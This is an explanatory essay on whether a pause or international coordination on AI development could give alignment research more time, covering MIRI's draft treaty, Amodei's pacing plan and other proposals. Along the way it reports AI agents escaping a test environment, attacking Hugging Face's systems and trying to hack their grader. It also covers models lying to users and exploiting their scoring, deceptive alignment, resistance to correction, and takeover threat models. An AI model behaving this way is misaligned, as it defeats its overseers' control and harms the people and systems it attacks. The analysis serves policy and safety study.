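# Whether International Coordination or a Pause Could Give Alignment Research More Time

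## What alignment research is and why it may need more time

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend, even when the systems are more capable than those people. Researchers have methods that work tolerably well on the models of 2026, but they cannot show that any method would work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some people worried about this gap want to slow or stop the growth of AI capabilities so that alignment research can catch up. Their proposals range from a two-week wait inside one company to a stable world order that could hold the technology back for centuries.

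### How developers train a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous body of text and code and have it predict each next piece from what came before. An algorithm measures the error in these predictions and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of words, the network can write, translate and program, because predicting text well takes much of the same knowledge.

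A pretrained model only continues text, so developers train it further to make it useful. They show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The scores may come from human raters, other AI models, or automatic checks such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers now do much of this training on agents, systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser.

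Developers choose a model's training data and how to score it, and the training algorithm finds parameters that score well. Nobody writes the model's goals into it line by line. Engineers can see every parameter and still have little idea what most of them do.

### What alignment researchers try to achieve

The score only approximates what the developers want, so a model can score well without doing what they want. A model that earns credit when its program passes the tests may learn to write good programs, or it may learn to tamper with the tests. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack and trying to hack the "grader" that evaluated them. (Dario Amodei is chief executive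 of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.) Researchers use the term "misalignment" when a system's goals or behavior diverge from what its developers intended.

Alignment researchers take several approaches. Some design better training signals. Interpretability researchers try to work out from a network's parameters what it is computing and why. Oversight researchers look for ways people, perhaps with AI help, could check work too difficult for them to do themselves.

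Success on present models may not carry over to later models, partly because good behavior has more than one possible cause. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) describes an online debate about pausing AI in which Nora Belrose took developers' success at making language models behave as a sign that alignment was going well. Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes, among others, replied that the same training could produce deceptive alignment, in which an AI is agreeable toward the humans who have power over it but secretly has different goals. An honest system and a deceptive one would both pass a test of behavior, so passing does little to show which one the developers have built. The debaters did not resolve the question. Three years later, a Google DeepMind researcher who signs as Xerxes wrote of the state of the art, "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when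 it matters."

Oversight has a similar weakness. Reinforcement learning needs a grader who can tell good work from bad, and humans will lose that ability at some point as AI approaches superintelligence. Mistakes may also become harder to correct. A developer can withdraw and retrain a chatbot that misbehaves, but a misaligned system much more capable than its developers might be able to prevent this. A good record so far is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary technology, though lessons from current models may still transfer. Amodei, for one, thinks these models are rich material for learning how to build AI well.

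### Compute, algorithms and recursive self-improvement

How long alignment researchers have depends on how quickly AI capabilities grow, which happens through increases in training compute and through algorithmic progress. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that chips perform to train a model. It rises when manufacturers make faster chips and when developers buy more chips or run them for longer. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute.

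If a developer uses an amount of compute *C*, and its methods are *A* times as efficient as in some base year, its training run is worth *C* × *A* in base-year terms. Researchers call this effective compute. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that *C* triples in a year and *A* doubles. Effective compute then grows sixfold. If governments freeze *C* but *A* keeps doubling every year, effective compute still doubles every year, and after ten years the frozen amount does what once took about a thousand times as much. Alexander concluded that, if research continued, people would eventually be able to train cutting-edge AI on laptops, even if that took decades.

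So far, human researchers have driven the growth of both *C* and *A*. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. A model writes code, proposes experiments and runs them. The results raise *A*, which makes the next model a better researcher, so the next rise in *A* comes sooner. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find and how long experiments must wait for chips.

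The loop is already partly running, with people still in charge of it. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its Claude models wrote the large majority of the code going into its codebase (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The most careful outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that since October 2025 benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of the old progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the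 change, and it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

These figures are less certain than they look. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, double their estimate from a few months earlier. That is far above the measured speed-up in the models, so either staff overestimate how much AI helps them or something other than their own output limits the pace.

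The concern for alignment research is serial time, meaning calendar time rather than the number of people or machines working at once. If four years of capability growth happen in two, alignment researchers have two fewer years to notice a problem, try a remedy and see whether it lasts. They would also have AI assistance, but AI has so far helped most measurably on tasks with a clear measure of success, and nobody has such a measure for whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

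### How long a delay people propose

Three terms distinguish the proposals. A pause is a deliberate, temporary stop to training more capable models. A halt is a pause that its backers want to continue until they judge alignment solved, which could take decades. Pacing means deliberately advancing capabilities more slowly than developers could.

The shortest delays last weeks. In November 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The wait slows the loop described above by making each generation start work on its successor a little later. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and said that Anthropic had also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei also supports a longer delay.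 In September, he argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. He wants to gain that time by pacing AI development, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing it infeasible and undesirable.

*AI 2040* is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen. Companies in several countries would keep scaling up under a "verified slowdown" and open nearly everything except their models' parameters to outside inspection, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

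Gaining several decades would require something closer to a total stop. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has since drafted a treaty for a halt, defended a stop in the 2023 debate, and Alexander could imagine one gaining "a few decades" before better chips and methods undermined it. The idea of waiting centuries or more comes from a different line of thought, the philosopher William MacAskill's proposal for a long reflection. This would be a secure period in which humanity works out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps, and it could outlast every existing state.

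### The public calls of 2023, 2025 and 2026

The first widely signed appeal came in March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, called on all AI labs to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter asked for a public and verifiable pause that included every key actor, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. Labs and outside experts were to spend the time writing shared safety protocols. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers at the start, including Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, also signed (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, 2023). The number of signers later passed 31,000.

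The pause did not happen. Even among sympathizers, few defended a simple six-month pause. Alexander reports that the organizers of the debate could find nobody to argue for it, though many of the participants had signed the letter. They saw the letter as a compromise between positions they held more firmly, and most people thought the companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway.

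In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute dropped the fixed term. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public firmly supports going ahead. The prohibition would not cover less ambitious AI. More than 71,000 people have signed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026) lists an unusual mixture of them: Bengio and his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

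The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 28, 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, initially had 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier developers. Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 a few days later. The signers wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, the signers made up about 4 percent of the combined staff of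 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with senior people heavily overrepresented.

### Four conditions

A delay of any of these lengths will end well only if four conditions are met. First, at least the states whose companies could build a frontier model must agree to it, since a developer outside the agreement can carry on. Second, the limits must hold against both cheating and algorithmic progress, which makes a fixed amount of compute more dangerous every year. Third, alignment research must progress during the delay, which depends partly on whether it can advance without ever more capable models to study. Fourth, whoever finally decides to build superintelligence must still want a good outcome, and that may be a different government from the one that signed, or a later generation with other values.

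A plan must meet all of these conditions to succeed. If, for illustration, each had an 80 percent chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were met, the plan would succeed about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). A longer delay makes some conditions easier to meet and others harder. One company can wait two weeks without a treaty, and its leaders' goals will change little in that time, but two weeks is very little time for research. A century would give researchers far more time, but the limits would have to hold despite a hundred years of improvements in chips and methods, and people not yet born would make the final decision.

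## The case for a halt lasting decades

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the best-known case for a long halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025), four of their colleagues set out what governments would have to do if they took this warning seriously. They drafted fifteen treaty articles, with a commentary on each. They offer the text as an example for negotiators to rework and describe many of its numbers as guesses.

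### Why stop before anyone knows where the danger begins

The argument starts from the difficulty of alignment. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have not yet solved problems much easier than aligning a superintelligence. Users can still "jailbreak" frontier models by wording requests so that the models do things their developers trained them to refuse. Models also still exploit loopholes in their scoring and lie to users, despite developers' efforts to prevent this. These failures show that current training does not give reliable control. They are little evidence of whether a solution is three years away or fifty, and MIRI does not claim to know.

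A failure with superintelligence would also be permanent if the system could stop its developers from correcting it. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake. If so, developers would have to solve those problems on the first try.

Even a modest chance of an irreversible mistake matters a great deal. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. According to the draft, a 10 percent chance of extinction would be reason enough to stop. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least that probability to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. It adds that nuclear regulators impose strict rules against accidents that are hundreds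 of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The comparison is inexact because engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident partly from how often components fail, whereas the 10 percent figure is the opinion of people who disagree widely with one another. A 10 percent risk also justifies a halt only if the halt would reduce the overall risk to the world, after accounting for cheating and conflict over enforcement.

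MIRI argues that a government that accepted all this but preferred to wait could not count on stopping just before the dangerous training run, because nobody could tell which run that was. Developers find out what a model can do by training and testing it, and they cannot confidently predict the result beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on their book's website, that preventing superintelligence "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely," because the critical thresholds are unknown.

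Stopping late would also be harder. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, so once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who might run a copy. If the model can do AI research, it can also help find more efficient training methods, which would undo limits on hardware. Scher and colleagues therefore want the halt to begin before AI can automate AI research. When they wrote, they thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. A year later, METR's findings at Anthropic suggested that this had changed. The draft mainly restricts training, and Scher and colleagues say that controlling what finished models do would take more invasive measures. A government that adopted the plan in late 2026 would probably need some of those measures too.

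The halt would have to be global. The authors estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but no other country did, the next developer would reach today's frontier in perhaps a couple of years.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough to sign, so they sketch a gradual route. The two governments would begin with joint declarations and shared monitoring of AI developments, then notify each other of large training runs, then test ways of verifying limits, and only then impose them. An earlier MIRI research agenda followed a similar order. Governments would first build an "Off Switch," the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI, and MIRI favored a coordinated halt at some later point. Rivals have reached arms control agreements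 gradually in the past, but this approach conflicts with MIRI's own warning that every year of delay spreads more chips around the world and lets developers do more with each chip.

### Who would decide, and what training they would allow

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Every new decision would need both governments' consent, and each could veto rulings by a technical body that handles daily administration. Scher and colleagues give the two countries this position because most frontier development happens there and no agreement could work without them. A small council can also respond quickly. If the head of the technical body saw an urgent danger, they could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

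The central rule bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Some developers had already exceeded that limit by 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier that year, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The authors deliberately set the limit low to leave a margin for algorithmic progress. They cite as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships they already had.

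By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. Many of these developers had published their models' parameters, so no government could recall every copy. The proposal would let people keep using these models, but it would ban training any existing model further with more than 10²³ FLOP, to stop developers from turning an old model into a much more capable one.

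Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require supervision. The developer would submit its code, its data and a compute estimate before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could examine the model during training and order a pause. Supervision would block dangerous runs and let the inspectors see how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. If methods had improved despite the agreement, the inspectors could lower the limits. Smaller runs would need no permission, and the technical body could grant exceptions for purposes such as medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

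### Finding and watching the chips

A limit on operations is useful only if inspectors can tell how many operations someone has performed. The draft therefore requires owners to keep any sizeable group of AI chips in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. The threshold is the equivalent of 16 H100s, a data-center chip made by Nvidia. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the threshold by accident.

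The number follows from the training limits. At an optimistic but realistic efficiency, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 16 perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. An owner could therefore carry out small runs on undeclared chips, but a forbidden run would be impractically slow. The table shows the times for larger clusters, calculated the same way, and Scher and colleagues' view of how easily states could find those clusters.

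| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Ease of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Possibly quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Easy |

The weak point is the 1,000-chip cluster, which could exceed the main limit in under two weeks. The authors do not know whether anyone would detect it. A cheater might also get the chips easily, since by their estimate smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. However, the limit is low enough to leave a margin, because that cluster would need more than three years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit. Better methods would shrink this margin, and how quickly they would do so is a separate problem.

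Governments would have 120 days to find and register their countries' clusters. They could use sales records, satellite images, electricity data, interviews with technicians and reports from whistleblowers. Owners would keep their clusters and could still run existing models on them while inspectors checked that nobody was training a forbidden one. If the inspectors could not confirm this, the chips would have to stay off. Other inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because so few companies can make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to make them.

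A stricter plan would destroy the chips. This would lengthen the breakout time, which is how long a country would need to build the forbidden system after abandoning the agreement. Without chips or factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure, leaving others plenty of time to intervene. The proposed agreement allows a shorter breakout time so that people can keep benefiting from existing AI, and relies on inspectors and the threat of enforcement to compensate.

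The draft also provides for short-notice inspections of suspected undeclared sites. A government would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors, but the council must first agree unanimously to send them, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. To compensate, each would gather its own intelligence and receive everything the technical body learned. A veto would still prevent the inspection, but it would at least look suspicious to the other side.

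### The ban on research

Limits on chips alone would not stop algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, alone saved about as much compute as two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might not need specialized chips.

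The draft would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites, which would help people evade inspectors. An international office would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. A ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing the research. Research on applications such as drug discovery or industrial robots could continue as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

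The authors think governments could enforce this because few people can do the work. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Officials could interview these researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organizations whose projects come close to the boundary. Governments could also pay them to do something else, as the United States and its partners did for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the law itself to deter many scientists, since most do not want to become criminals. They admit that some would carry on, but more slowly, without funding or the help of respectable colleagues.

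One obvious objection is that a liberal state should not forbid people to study or publish mathematics and computer science. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea." Their main defense is that allowing the research would eventually lead to something worse. Once ordinary computers could train dangerous AI, governments would have to either accept that or monitor everyone's machines. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring would be possible and consider it morally undesirable anyway. They also cite the U.S. Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made whole categories of nuclear information secret by default, even when a private person had discovered it.

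That precedent shows that a democracy can pass such a law, but the law's constitutionality remains unsettled. In 1979 the U.S. government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The AI ban would also be harder to confine than a ban on atomic weapons research, because identifying "research that would materially advance toward superintelligence" requires predicting where an idea will lead. Officials could redraw the boundary, and the commentary already mentions brain-inspired AI and the mapping of neural connections as fields they might add. Some alignment research would fall close to the boundary too, because a better training signal can make a model both more obedient and more capable. A halt meant to give alignment researchers time would thus require some of them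 to get their experiments approved. MIRI's reply to the objection is strong if methods would keep improving at the historical rate, since a limit on chips alone would then produce only a short delay, but the reply does not make the ban as narrow as MIRI hopes.

### Enforcement against outsiders

States that join could keep their AI chips and buy more, while states that refuse could buy neither chips nor the machines that make them. This would give governments a reason to sign and slow AI development in those that don't.

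If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft then authorizes "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A state that acted would have to explain its action publicly, keep it proportionate, and stop once the threat was gone. It could not use the danger as a pretext to annex territory or change a regime. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review each action afterwards. David Abecassis, a co-author, describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition against a shared threat.

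A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment, and it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. The authors wrote this clause in response to the example of North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. They state the threat of force openly so that nobody misjudges it.

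Yudkowsky and Soares think that members would rarely need to use force. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page from the book's website, they argue that a leader who understood the danger would no more race to superintelligence than start a nuclear war. They say that people who expect defections are imagining a leader who sees a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They grant that some state might take that gamble, but they consider those odds wildly wrong.

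This is a problem for the argument from a 10 percent risk. That risk may persuade a cautious government to sign, but a reckless one could read it as a 90 percent chance of winning. The less certain leaders are of disaster, the more the halt depends on inspectors and weapons. A draft that includes airstrikes therefore fits the range of expert opinion better than the hope that every government will come to see building superintelligence as suicide.

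### Whether the monitoring would serve authoritarian rule

For decades, officials would know where every large group of AI chips was, approve the larger permitted training runs and keep track of researchers' jobs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse these powers, but they argue that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, they write, perhaps one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little to stop them from making their rule permanent. A halt would give societies time to create institutions that could prevent this.

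They also observe that governments already do much of what the agreement would require. The U.S. government inspects nuclear facilities, controls exports, restricts nuclear research and carries out extensive surveillance. They recommend limiting the new powers to a narrow legal purpose, being open about their use, and having several countries control them.

The comparison with a handful of owners is most convincing for readers who think that developers might soon succeed in aligning a superintelligence. MIRI considers that unlikely, so it sees survival as the main benefit of the halt and thinks this justifies the surveillance. The surveillance would harm some people more than others, though. International inspectors would look for hidden chips, but they would not protect a Chinese or American researcher whose government used the employment records against him. The draft offers some protection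 by forbidding retaliation against whistleblowers and asking other members to give them asylum. But a government could still use the AI it already has for surveillance at home, since the draft's limits mainly concern training, chips and research.

A longer halt would make this worse. Citizens might tolerate emergency powers for five years and remember what they were for, but after forty years the agencies that hold them would be an ordinary part of the state. The proposed safeguards would have to work for as long as the halt did, and the proposal covers maintaining them in much less detail than finding chips.

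### Why decades, and why not leave the problem to AI

Scher and colleagues grant that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk compared with the current race, but they want an agreement that can last for decades because nobody can tell in advance whether five years would be enough. Governments could end a long halt early if alignment turned out to be easy. But if it turned out to be hard and a shorter agreement was about to expire, they would have to renegotiate under pressure from companies ready to resume. Scher and colleagues also want time for problems that alignment would not solve, such as mass unemployment, the misuse of AI and the concentration of power.

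This is an argument for leaving the end date open, and it is more convincing than the case for any particular number of years. MIRI has no model that yields a figure such as thirty years. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the world has avoided a large nuclear war for more than eighty years since the invention of the atomic bomb, and write that eighty years before superintelligence "might well be enough." They base the figure on how long nuclear restraint has lasted so far, not on an estimate of how long alignment research will need.

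A much shorter pause might suffice if AI systems could do the research. OpenAI set up a team to automate alignment research, which it later disbanded, and Anthropic's alignment scientists have such automation as a main aim. Scher and colleagues say the plan might work if developers had a detailed version of it and acted with far more caution than they do now. They refuse to rely on it for two reasons. The first AI systems that match human researchers may not be able to solve alignment for superintelligence quickly, while more capable systems, which would have a better chance, would be more dangerous if misaligned. Developers would also need either an assistant that was already aligned or a way to get honest work out of one that was not, and good grounds for believing they had succeeded.

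The reasoning is a sound warning against relying entirely on automation, but it does not show that automation will fail. Current systems might help a good deal long before anyone had to trust one with the entire problem, and experiments are needed to determine how much they have helped so far. The draft would let researchers keep using existing models, but it would not let anyone train a much stronger assistant for them. Human researchers would therefore have to do a larger share of the work, which is another reason MIRI's halt needs to last so long.

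### Conditions for lifting the halt

The agreement has no expiry date. It would end when AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, and Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for judging that:

- The field of alignment research has spent years successfully solving alignment problems.
- Experts have reached an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence.
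- Governments have strong controls against the misuse and spread of dangerous AI.
- A globally monitored project exists to develop the technology with due caution.

Governments could add other conditions, such as a way to deal with unemployment or the concentration of power. The paper leaves the details open. Its last condition means companies would not simply resume the race on the day the ban ended.

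The first two conditions are the hardest to apply. During the halt, researchers could build their record only on models from before the agreement and on new ones below the limit. Success with those models might not carry over to superintelligence, so experts would need to understand AI well enough to predict how a far more capable system would behave. Nobody can now say exactly what would count as understanding it that well. A strict reading of the conditions could therefore keep the halt in place indefinitely, while a loose one might let it end after a few good years of research.

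Washington and Beijing would decide which interpretation applies. An amendment takes effect when the council agrees unanimously, and other members may only make recommendations. The council would hold a review conference every three years, where other members could speak but not vote. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 also asked for strong public support before anyone went ahead, but MIRI's four conditions do not include this.

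The halt might also end before anyone had met the conditions. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders who suspected a secret project abroad might have to choose between letting a rival finish first and leaving the agreement to build superintelligence themselves. Even a false suspicion could have that effect, so inspectors have to catch cheats and also convince honest governments when nobody is cheating.

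### The proposals of ControlAI and Anthony Aguirre

Andrea Miotti, who founded the nonprofit ControlAI, wants a narrower ban that targets superintelligence itself. His earlier proposal, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), was close to MIRI's plan. It called for banning the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of compute and negotiating an agency to enforce the ban. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Persuasion, Miotti (2026) argues that no technical solution in sight would keep humans in control of AI vastly more capable than they are, and that inspectors could enforce a ban as long as building such systems still requires huge data centers and rare chips. Treaty members would deter non-members with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. He does not mention military strikes,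 give a limit in FLOP, or say how long the ban should last or what would end it.

In September 2026, Miotti also rejected pacing in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He wrote that slowing down on the way to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat of extinction, but that AI in general was vital for defense, science and the economy. ControlAI had by then drafted a bill that the Labour politician Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralize, displace or get around the human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

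Banning only superintelligence is easier to defend politically than banning the kind of training runs that developers carried out years ago, because it targets what people fear and leaves other AI alone. But the definition depends on what a system can do, and developers learn that only after they have trained it. By then they have already broken the law and may have caused a disaster. The bill tries to address this by having authorities monitor and restrict "precursors," the resources that someone could use to build superintelligence. Officials would then have to decide which chips, training runs and research count as precursors, and would face most of the choices that Scher and colleagues made in their draft. The practical difference in scope may therefore be smaller than Miotti's assurances about other AI suggest.

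Persuasion, which published Miotti's argument, ran a reply in July 2026 titled *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. It dismisses the threat as a science fiction trope and argues that the claim becomes much more plausible if "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity." AI might, for example, help scientists design a universal vaccine. But a technology can be useful in this way and still escape control, so the substitution does not answer Miotti's argument. The reply's doubts about whether a ban is realistic are more serious, because they apply even if Miotti is right about the danger.

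Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who cofounded the Future of Life Institute, would draw the line earlier than Miotti. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues for closing the "gates" to both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across cognitive tasks. Developers would instead build powerful tools that remain under human control. MIRI's draft would halt development at about the same point, before AI reaches the human level and can automate AI research. MIRI considers human-level AI dangerous mainly as the last step before superintelligence, while Aguirre would not want it to replace people even if AI advanced no further.

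None of these plans ends on a fixed date. Scher and colleagues list Aguirre's essay among the proposals to prevent superintelligence until humanity is ready. According to Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, ControlAI backed the 2025 call for a prohibition, and so endorsed its requirement of scientific consensus and public support before the prohibition is lifted. The Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence, and would stop AI development more generally until the United States had established safety regulations. Congress could write such regulations within a year or two, but it could not legislate a solution to alignment, so supporters of a long halt want to wait for the research itself.

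## The case for a shorter slowdown spent studying capable models

A halt lasting decades would leave alignment researchers with old models and small new ones. Supporters of a shorter slowdown think much of that time would be wasted. They argue that research is most useful when models are capable enough to help with it and to fail in ways researchers can learn from, but not yet capable enough to escape control. They want to lengthen that period by slowing the growth of capabilities.

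### Why Amodei wants to slow down now

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were incapable of serious deception or cyberattacks. He compared studying such dangers in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 cheat and break into computer systems, so researchers can observe these failures, change the training and check whether the failures stop.

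Holden Karnofsky saw 2023 differently at the time. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he wrote that researchers could already learn "a huge amount" about alignment from the best models. He also thought it was hard to rule out that a modest increase in scale would produce catastrophic risks. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, so he was not a hostile outsider. Amodei's comparison fits some kinds of research better than others. Nobody could have learned from GPT-4 how a swarm of agents behaves, but interpretability researchers had plenty to work on.

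Two developments persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown. The first, he writes, is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems help build their successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned AI swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He therefore wants an extra year or two for alignment work before models reach that level.

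His September plan had three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as some banks have supervisors working inside them. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments, because some coordination between competitors is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they could verify compliance.

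### What Amodei wants the law to require

In November, Amodei turned part of this plan into five principles for US legislation. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*:

1. A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
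2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Embedded evaluators would check that safety practices were adequate and that companies followed them.
4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
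5. A model that reached certain levels of capability could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei therefore accepts that the government should sometimes stop AI development, but he rejects a general stop that does not depend on a finding about a particular model. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

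Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the first reason is an argument only against a pause that China does not join. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. He also says Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how the company would find out if it could not. The second omission matters because a promise to stop in response to bad news does little good if the news comes too late.

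Mowshowitz supports the rules on risk reports, testing and evaluators but doubts they would have much force. A company could satisfy the law by writing a risk report from which regulators would learn little. He adds that the companies that promised evaluators employee-like access have not fully provided it, partly to protect trade secrets.

### How much time a waiting period would gain

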